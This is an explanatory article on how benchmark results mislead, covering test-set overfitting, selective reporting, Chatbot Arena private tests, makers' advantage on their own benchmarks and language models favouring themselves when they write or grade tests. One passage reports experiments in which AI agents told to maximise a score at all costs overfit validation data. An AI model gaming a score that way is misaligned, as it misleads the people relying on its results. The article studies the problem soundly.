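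Raw percentages make the later models look slightly better, because the same increase in difficulty takes fewer points off a score near 100%. Recht and colleagues also used a probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which largely corrects for this. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the much older CudaConvNet both lose about 0.45. On ImageNet, PNASNet loses 0.36 and AlexNet 0.31. The ImageNet difference could reflect slight overfitting, but new pictures that varied more in difficulty would have the same effect.

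Harder pictures can explain most of the drop. On average, 71% of workers agreed that a picture in the original ImageNet set showed its category. Recht and colleagues built a new set with similar agreement (73%), and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. On a second set, with 85% agreement, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. On a third, made from the pictures with the most agreement (93%), accuracy was 2.1 points higher. The researchers had removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three sets, yet the choice of pictures alone changed the average score by 14 points.

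The experiment could not detect overfitting that inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, because old and new models would then have lost equally. But other evidence also suggests that the effect is usually small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

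Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, such as how fast the model learns. They compared the combination that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing by test score inflated the results, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as how the data happened to be split. The ranking barely changed if every model was tuned on the test set, but it was unfair to compare a model tuned this way with one tuned on other data. Fregonara and colleagues cite an experiment by Koleiev and colleagues in which a model deliberately tuned on the test set climbed into the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

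Honest researchers may overfit so little for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that they often ignore small gains and build only on clear improvements, which is an informal version of the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods are simple to describe. In their experiments, an agent given a summary of at most 32 tokens, too short to record the quirks of thousands of test items, could largely reproduce another agent's results without access to the validation data.

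The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. That advantage disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce the work from a short summary. The reassuring results from human research may therefore not apply to developers or automated systems that optimise only for a higher score.

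### The case for trusting rankings over scores

Moritz Hardt, who developed the Ladder with Avrim Blum, argues in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracy figures often change even between similar datasets, while the order of the models tends to stay the same. If a new test is harder for every model, all the scores fall, but the better models still rank higher.

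Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this more stringently than Recht and colleagues had. They built a dataset from noisy web data that was as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

This is good evidence about large differences between models but less useful for small ones. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, NASNet moved from fourth to first and PNASNet from first to third. Only 0.4 points had separated them on the original test, and both rounded to 72.2% on the new one, so the ranking at the top was largely due to chance.

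Hardt also accepts that the argument is weaker for language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same pictures, so differences in the results came from the designs. Language models learn from different data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has had more training relevant to the test. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by giving the models equal training.

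Language model rankings often combine many tasks, which creates another difficulty. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders. For example, suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats Model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

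### The best of many equal systems

Picking the best result can also inflate a score when nobody uses the test results to improve the model. Suppose a company makes 27 equally good versions of a model, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true accuracy plus a random error, so the company publishes the score with the most favourable error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published score will on average be about two standard errors above the true accuracy. The table applies this to a 500-item test and a true accuracy of 80%, where one standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

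| Equal versions tested | Expected inflation in standard errors | Expected inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The inflation is smaller when the versions are tested on the same items, because an easy set raises all their scores alike. If the errors in those scores have correlation *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.75, the best score of 27 is inflated by only about one standard error.

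In practice the versions usually differ in quality, and picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to find a good one. The mistake is publishing the score used to pick it as though it came from a fresh test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem, the winner's curse, for developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best result. A simple fix is to choose the winner on some items and measure it on others.

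### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Since people keep bringing new prompts, nobody can memorise an answer key. The site calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the gap between two ratings *R* to the chance of winning:

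P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests. It found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased models under disguised names and withhold the results they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 models in this way in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

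To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is within ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose among many results benefits from noise.

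The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

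The formula for equal versions suggests a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal versions would be overrated by about 14 points. The wider margins in the identical-copy experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, which would give the best of 27 equal versions a gain of about 22 points. Luck of this size can move a model above several close rivals, but it can't make a poor model look like one of the best.

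LMArena also argues that the inflation fades as visitors cast new votes after a model's release. If a developer tested more than ten models at once, LMArena plans to label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. If there were also 2,000 earlier votes and they still count, half of the inflation would remain at that point. Singh and colleagues want stricter rules that would require the Arena to publish every result permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

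The sides also dispute whether access was fair. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. But it promised to state this explicitly in a future policy, which suggests the existing wording was unclear. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

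New votes can correct for luck but not for training aimed at the Arena's voters. Developers receive prompts from the contests their models take part in, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

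When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the model it released to the public was not the one that had earned its high Arena ranking, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. Collecting more votes would only have given a more precise rating of a model that the public could not use.

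## How a benchmark comes to favour its maker's system

Chatbot Arena does not belong to any of the companies whose models it ranks. Many other benchmarks come from people whose own system is in the comparison, such as a company launching a model or researchers proposing a new method. The maker's advantage is the extra score or rank that a system gets because its builder designed, ran or chose the benchmark.

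*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) describes two ways this advantage arises, neither of which requires dishonesty. Researchers can tailor the test to their system, for example by picking datasets on which it does well. They can also develop the system on the same data that they later use to compare it with rivals.

### Which problems go in

Even a well-meaning choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the rankings of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, the eight-task successor to GLUE, using each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and the order of the top three or top five changed with almost every set. Most of the models were variants of one design, so small differences in score may have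 been enough to reorder them.

The same thing happened with images when the researchers compared 32 models on 19 tasks. The tasks fell into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist pictures such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene. A different model did best in each group. Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method's success depends both on its merit and on whether its field happens to have adopted tasks that suit it.

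The form of the tasks can also favour one kind of system. In seven of the eight tasks that Dehghani and colleagues count in GLUE, a system must judge how two pieces of text relate to each other. This suits transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, because they can process both texts together. Equally practical tasks of a different form might have encouraged other designs.

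A maker who chooses tasks after seeing the results can favour its own system much more. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that reporting only four well-chosen datasets could make 46% of the forecasting models in its experiment look like the best one. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard methods on 66 datasets and showed that selective reporting could make the weaker one look significantly better (*p* ≈ 0.003).

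*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) showed how selecting datasets can make a bad method look good. Its example, "First Quarter Truncation", deletes the first quarter of every series of measurements and then compares series in the usual way. Tests on the whole archive confirmed that this is a bad idea, but it beat the usual method on all 20 of the datasets selected.

### How much each kind of problem counts

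Two makers can agree on every item and still disagree about the winner. Suppose a benchmark has two types of task. System A solves 90% of the first type and 60% of the second, while System B solves 70% and 75%. If the first type makes up a share *w* of the test, A leads when

90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) > 70*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

This simplifies to 35*w* > 15, so A leads only if the first type makes up more than 3/7 of the test, or about 43%.

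| Share of the first type | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| 40% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

A maker can cross that line without appearing to change the weights. With 200 items of the first type and 300 of the second, B wins by 73% to 72%. If A's maker removes 50 items of the second type, perhaps because their wording is unclear, A wins by 73.3% to 72.8%, provided the systems' success rates stay the same. A's maker could also keep all 500 items and average the two task types equally, which gives A 75% and B 72.5%. Averaging over items and averaging over task types are both common, and a maker could defend either.

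### What counts as a good result

The choice of what to score can matter more than the weights. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasting methods on the sales of their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace for technicians. The company's own method takes sales from the same month last year and adjusts them for recent momentum. It came second of 19 at forecasting total sales, with no rival significantly better, but 23rd of 25 at forecasting sales to each of 1,887 customers.

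The two comparisons differed slightly in their methods and dates, but the company's method still fell from second to 17th when both used the same 19 methods and the same dates. Giving large customers more weight did not prevent the drop either. When customers are added together, their individual ups and downs largely cancel out, leaving a smooth seasonal pattern that almost any method can follow. The company could have truthfully advertised second place and left out the rest, but Islam and Mohammed published both results. They also found the same reversal on public retail data.

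Machine learning offers many such choices. Dehghani and colleagues note that the ranking of some recommender systems, which suggest films or products, changes when researchers use a different metric. Papers that tested programs on old Atari video games used different numbers of games, different rules for when a game ended, and different ways of summarising the results. The few games in which programs score far above humans dominate the mean but not the median, so the two measures can rank the same programs differently.

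Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how far such choices can move a ranking. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive and varied four decisions:

- **Datasets:** all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients or those with few (9 options).
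- **Metric:** one that also checks whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, or one that checks only whether the method puts patients in the right order of risk (2 options).
- **Failures:** how to fill the gap when a method produces no result, for example with the score of a random guess or with the average of the method's other runs (4 options).
- **Combining results:** the mean, the median, the average rank or the number of wins (4 options).

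These make 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four more came second. Even the remaining method, which ignores everything known about the individual patient, came third at least once. Ten of the 13 also came last or tied for last at least once.

Because an honest researcher would not search all 288 combinations for a favourable one, Nießl and colleagues simulated someone who makes the four decisions one at a time and each time keeps the option that ranks a favourite method highest. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from any of the 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the 13, changing one or two of the original decisions was enough. The metric and the datasets had the largest effects, and rankings varied more with fewer datasets.

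The result comes from one study in which many of the methods performed about equally well, so a tiny change in score could move a method several places. The rankings still weren't arbitrary, since a method that used only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations. A maker with a large lead would have less need for favourable choices, but leading AI models are often only a few points apart.

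### How well the rivals are set up

A maker who runs rivals' systems also decides how much effort to put into them. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues write that a fair comparison should give every method the same prior information, suitable settings and a fair share of computing time. Researchers should also spend as much time implementing and debugging one method as another. A maker will find the last condition almost impossible to meet because it has already spent months or years on its own system. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) warns that researchers promoting a new method probably give rival methods less attention than neutral researchers would.

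Running each rival at its default settings favours the maker if the maker's own settings come from experiments on similar problems, even though the comparison looks even-handed. The choice of harness can also favour the maker. DeepSWE-preview, for example, kept up with Devstral-2 only in the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. If they had published only that comparison, it would have favoured their model even though every number in it was correct.

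The maker can also run the test far more often. Dehghani and colleagues compare extra access to a test set to buying more lottery tickets. If the maker publishes its best result from many runs but runs an equally good rival only once, its own system will usually score higher by luck. The lead grows if the maker also studies the system's failures and changes it to avoid them.

Experiments by Fregonara and colleagues showed that tuning on a test matters less when everyone does it. Dehghani and colleagues suggest limiting the tuning budget so that a comparison depends less on how much computing power each developer can afford.

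### What gets published

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, put several of these steps together to promote a method that they had invented for the purpose. AINET uses one standard technique, the random forest, to adjust another, a form of regression called the elastic net. The inventors expected no benefit from this. They registered a plan for testing it on simulated patient data and found that it performed almost exactly like the ordinary elastic net, and no better than a simpler regression. They then made three changes:

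1. They altered the simulated data until AINET beat the simpler regression under some conditions.
2. They removed the elastic net, the rival that AINET could not beat.
3. They reported only a favourable selection of the remaining conditions and rivals.

AINET now looked like an improvement, although nobody had falsified a number. Each change has a respectable justification, since researchers often explore new conditions, leave out near-duplicates and shorten their tables. Pawel and colleagues therefore do not accuse other researchers of cheating. They think pressure to publish new and superior methods can lead honest researchers to favour their own method in this way without noticing.

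*The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that readers of a paper can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose a subset of datasets before or after seeing the results. The same is true when a company's launch announcement gives ten benchmark scores without saying how many other benchmarks the company ran.

### Tests that a model writes or grades

A benchmark can favour its maker's system even when nobody intends it to. Writing test items by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have language models write the items, grade the answers, or both. This leaves several of the maker's decisions to a model, whose tendencies can favour its own answers.

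In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied three leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little online text (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best. The averages are below 2 because tied translations apparently shared the better rank.

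| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test. Any two of the models can instead be compared on the test made by the third, which avoids using either model's own test. Gemini beat GPT-4.1 on Claude's test, GPT-4.1 narrowly beat Claude on Gemini's, and Gemini beat Claude on GPT-4.1's. These results are consistent and put Claude last, yet Claude won its own test by a wider margin than either of the others won theirs.

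Xu and colleagues measure the bias as

bias = (a model's average rank on its own test) − (its average rank on the other models' tests)

A negative number means the model favours itself. To separate the effects of writing and judging, the researchers had an independent translation-scoring program grade the texts the models had written. They also had the models judge translations of texts written by people.

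| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Judging produced more bias than writing for all three models. Doing both produced more bias than writing alone, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the two effects compound. But only Claude was also more biased when it did both than when it only judged. The rows come from different texts, so they need not add up, but they are weak evidence that the two effects always reinforce each other.

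The bias from writing seems to come partly from repetition. The models had little command of these languages, and each fell back on its own stock patterns, which it could translate more easily than its rivals could. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated themselves heavily, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. When the researchers kept only the most varied quarter of each model's texts, this bias shrank for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

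The bias was usually smaller in languages that the models know well. On open-ended prompts in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2, as much as in Bemba. A biased judge can still be useful when the systems differ greatly in quality. For example, the same three models ranked a set of weaker, openly available ones in nearly the same order.

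A weakness of this measure is that it treats the other two models' opinion as the truth. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, instead compare a model's results on its own test with its results on a test that people made. Because one test may be harder than the other, they first divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

bias = (own score / reference average on the model's own test) − (own score / reference average on the human-made test)

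Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 70% on the human-made test, where they also average 70%. Its score divided by their average is 1.10 on the first test and 1.00 on the second, so the bias is 0.10. Across seven models, the measured bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues then estimated three sources of the bias in mathematics:

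- **Wrong answer keys (0.092).** A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. It gets a mark for the wrong answer, while a rival with the right answer gets none. The researchers measured this by having models write keys for questions that people had written.
- **Choice of topics (0.025).** Models tend to ask about things they know. Here another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reworded the questions and supplied the answers in place of human experts.
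- **Style (0.021).** A model may find questions easier to understand in its own wording. The researchers tested this by having each model rephrase questions that people had written.

The three sources overlap, since they add up to more than the total. Wrong answer keys were the largest source in language understanding too. The human-made tests are also an imperfect standard, because some of the models had apparently seen them in training. This raises those models' scores on the tests and makes their bias look smaller than it is.

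The remedy, SILENCER, has several models make the test together. They pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and check each answer key against the other models' answers. SILENCER then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree best with the combined test, and repeats this until the weights settle. On average over three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with results on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

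Most of the improvement came from using several makers. In one mathematics experiment, the repairs to topics, wording and keys lowered the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests of different models then lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it to 0.014. This works when the models' biases differ. If most of them share a wrong belief, the combined test will keep it, and a weighting that rewards agreement may strengthen it.

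### Telling a neglected problem from a skewed test

The reason a maker's system comes first on the maker's test is often innocent. Suppose a company notices that no benchmark covers handwritten referral letters between doctors. It builds a system to read them and a benchmark, which might not otherwise exist, to find out whether the system works. The company's system scores 85% and the best general-purpose model 60%. Nobody else has worked on the problem, so the company would probably lead on a fair test too.

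Van Mechelen and colleagues accept that people who propose a new method usually want to show that it does something useful that existing methods do not. They ask these people to disclose how they chose their datasets, even if they chose them because the new method did well on them, and to include cases in which it fails. A company that publishes such failures gives readers some reason to trust its choices. Islam and Mohammed, for example, reported that their employer's method came 23rd of 25.

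First place alone doesn't show whether a test is skewed, but a dated plan could show that the company fixed its rules for choosing letters, its metric and its treatment of unreadable answers before it ran any system. The company could also have its analysts work with the labels "Method A" and "Method B" until the end, a form of blinding that Nießl and colleagues recommend. Blinding would not help if the company had already picked letters that suited its system.

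Outsiders can check the weights against real use. If 60% of the letters that hospitals receive are the type the company's system reads best, a benchmark with the same share is fair, however much it helps the company. If the real share is 20%, the company should explain why its test has 60%. Outsiders can also recalculate the ranking under other defensible choices, as Nießl and colleagues did. A 25-point lead that remains under nearly all of them is unlikely to come from a convenient metric.

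A stronger check is to have someone else collect new letters under the published rules. All the systems may score lower if the new letters are harder. But if the company's system loses its lead while its rivals score about the same as before, the original letters probably favoured it, or the company had tuned the system to them. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* similarly tested four methods under study designs that their inventors had not chosen, and three did worse.

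Rivals may also catch up once they start working on the problem, and this is harder to interpret. If they had neglected the problem, practice on the benchmark should also make their systems better at reading referral letters in hospitals. If practice raises only their benchmark scores, the benchmark was probably rewarding some peculiarity of its own, and the company's early lead may have come from that peculiarity too.

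## How large the maker's advantage is and what reduces it

The best measurements of the maker's advantage come from computational biology and statistics, where researchers publish many competing methods for the same task. The paper that introduces a method usually compares it with older ones. Other researchers often repeat the comparison later, which shows how the method performs when its inventors are not running the test.

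### New methods in their inventors' own papers

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, by Anne-Laure Boulesteix, Sabine Lauer and Manuel Eugster, screened about 5,100 articles from seven leading journals, published between 2010 and 2012. It kept 55 that compared methods for sorting data into categories on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

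None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. Roughly a third claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. Another third claimed similar accuracy plus another benefit, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that it did about as well. By contrast, five of the 12 papers without a new method named no clear winner.

This pattern could arise without anyone skewing a test, because researchers rarely publish failures. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which doesn't actually work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it looks good, so readers see only the two successes.

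*The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) is a similar survey of 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods. None of the papers presented a method as good but not the best. Most of those that reported their method as the best used only one or two metrics. When researchers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues partly blame journals for requiring researchers to compare their own methods with others, which makes the researchers "judge, jury and executioner".

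Neither survey shows how the same methods performed when other people tested them. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, checked this for methods that clean up data from one type of laboratory chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that appeared together in the paper introducing the newer one and again in at least one later paper by other people. The later paper often introduced a third method, whose makers had a reason to want it to win but no obvious reason to care which of the two older methods did better.

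The researchers counted the results in two ways, with a tie as half a win:

| What they counted | Newer method won in the paper that introduced it | Newer method won in later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs of methods) | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate experiments within papers (28 pairs) | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about 50% of the time. In both rows, their lead over 50% in later papers was roughly a third of the lead in their inventors' papers. The newer methods therefore seem to have been better on average, but much less reliably than first reported.

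These percentages measure how often the newer method won, not by how much. They cover only 27 studies in one narrow field, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the methods. Many of the comparisons involve the same methods, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate margins of error. A gap of 20 to 30 points is still large. General progress in the field can't explain it, because each pair serves as its own control.

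### Methods tested on another team's design

*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) investigated the cause of this gap with two pairs of methods, testing each method using the datasets, rival methods and metrics that the inventors of the other method in its pair had chosen. The first pair, PINSPlus and NEMO, use molecular data to sort cancer patients into subtypes. The second, SFMEB and MBCdeg, detect genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another.

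| Method | On its inventors' own design | On the other team's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | First of 4 methods | Fourth of 8 at best, depending on the metric |
| NEMO | First or joint first of 8 on two of four metrics | First of 4 |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good in many settings, very poor in some | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

The researchers also changed the datasets, rival methods and metrics separately, and the datasets made the most difference. This was surprising for PINSPlus, because both teams had taken their data from the same public archive, and all ten types of cancer that NEMO's team used were also in the PINSPlus team's data. PINSPlus found subtypes with significantly different survival in nine of those ten cancers when its own team had prepared the data, but it was among the three worst methods on that measure when NEMO's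 team had prepared them.

NEMO was the only method that held up well. Its inventors took their test design from a comparison they had published before NEMO, so they could not have fitted the design to NEMO's results. One case can't show that this is why NEMO did better, but the result is what one would expect if much of the advantage comes from the freedom to choose a test design.

The experiment included only four methods. The researchers needed papers with published code that still ran, so the inventors of these methods were unusually open. A method may also do worse on another team's design for reasons other than bias, because the data may be of a kind it was never meant for or the people running it may know it less well. The researchers warn against concluding that any of the four is good or bad in general.

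### Ten document-reading benchmarks

Few measurements in AI are as careful as these, apart from the experiments on tests that language models write or grade themselves. *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium* (Omer, 2026) has the most striking figures. Omer, who writes for Artifex, which sells document software, collected 13 public leaderboards for programs that turn scanned pages and other documents into usable text. Ten of them included a system linked to the benchmark's maker or sponsor. By Omer's count, all ten of those systems were in the top three on 1 September 2026, and seven were first.

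| Benchmark | Maker or sponsor | Linked system | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParseBench | LlamaIndex | LlamaParse Agentic | 1 |
| Nanonets IDP Leaderboard | Nanonets | Nanonets OCR-3 | 1 |
| OpenDataLoader Bench | OpenDataLoader | OpenDataLoader (hybrid) | 1 |
| SCORE | Unstructured | Unstructured's own system | 1 |
| RealDocBench | Extend | Extend's own system | 1 |
| LongExtractionBench | Reducto (sponsor) | Reducto Deep Extract | 1 |
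| MORE | Tencent researchers | HunyuanOCR | 1 |
| OmniDocBench | OpenDataLab | MinerU2.5-Pro | 2 |
| olmOCR-Bench | Allen Institute for AI | olmOCR 2 | 3 |
| MDPBench | Researchers behind MonkeyOCRv2 | MonkeyOCRv2-B | 3 |

The links vary in strength. Reducto sponsored its benchmark, for instance, while LlamaIndex published its own. Omer also had to choose one headline result for each leaderboard, and a benchmark with several metrics may have a different leader on each. Artifex competes with some of these companies, so it has a reason to question their leaderboards.

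Even if every row is right, the count can't show how much of the success comes from skewed tests. Companies that specialise in reading documents should do well on tests of reading documents, whoever writes them. Unpublished losses could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 companies each test their system against rivals on a fair benchmark of their own, and ten finish in the top three. If only those ten publish their benchmarks, anyone who counts the published ones will find ten successes out of ten. Omer recognises both explanations, and also that makers may choose better settings for their own system or tune it repeatedly on their own test.

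A system's results on other people's benchmarks are more informative. HunyuanOCR came first on MORE with 92.42 but 18th on OmniDocBench with 89.95, where OpenDataLab's own system came second with 95.75. olmOCR 2 came third on its maker's benchmark and 21st of 22 on PDF Parse Bench, but the PDF Parse Bench result covers only table extraction, so olmOCR 2 may simply be weak at tables. Measuring the advantage properly would require comparing all ten systems' ranks on their makers' benchmarks with their ranks on other people's, on tests of the same skills and against the same rivals.

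### Which benchmarks AI developers report

A developer may gain from a benchmark it didn't make just by choosing to report it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted in their launch announcements during 2025. It found 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with just one model. Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

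Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and about half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. But other people made at least 110 of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, even if all 36 are among them. Developers therefore have much more room to be selective with other people's benchmarks than with their own.

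They also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but they presented it as one in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. In others they listed it under categories such as reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

The study measures how much opportunity makers have to gain an advantage, but not how large that advantage is. A developer may have a good reason to use an uncommon test, for instance if its model does something that other models can't. Baack and colleagues also left out the technical documents that come with many models, where developers may report more benchmarks. Still, a buyer who relies on launch announcements will often find no shared test for comparing two models.

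### CursorBench

Cursor sells a programming tool that runs its own models and those of rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It built CursorBench because public benchmark scores had stopped matching what developers thought of new models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. The tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's tool and are often vague. One is just an error report and the word "fix". Another gives the wrong location for the fault, to test whether the model will point out the mistake.

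Cursor's own model did poorly on an early version of Cursor's benchmark. BestHub's *Cursor’s Own Large‑Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE‑bench Rankings* lists six models, with Cursor's Composer 1.5 fifth at 44.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first at 58.2. On SWE-bench, which Cursor did not make, Composer 1.5 was last of the six but only 6 points behind Opus 4.6. Relative to its rivals, Composer 1.5 did better on Cursor's test than on SWE-bench against two of them and worse against the other three.

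Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, was much closer to the leaders. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the model's results on CursorBench and on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Cursor published the model's scores on two other outside tests.

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
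| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at default effort | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, rivals at very high effort in their own tools | 63 | 67 | 65 |

Cursor could truthfully report that its model, Composer 2.5, came first or third on CursorBench, depending on the rivals' settings. With the rivals at full effort, it came third both there and on the outside index, so Cursor's own test did not change its rank. The largest difference from CursorBench was on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 led Composer 2.5 by more than 13 points rather than about 1. SWE-bench Multilingual is a poor standard for comparison because Cursor's model fell to last place there once a Cursor researcher stopped models from looking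 up existing fixes.

The harness may matter more than the choice of tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated copy of its own tool. On the Artificial Analysis index, Composer 2.5 beat the Anthropic and OpenAI models when they ran in Cursor's tool, and lost to them only when they ran at high effort in their own makers' tools. A comparison inside Cursor therefore helps Composer, but it is also the right comparison for someone who has already chosen Cursor.

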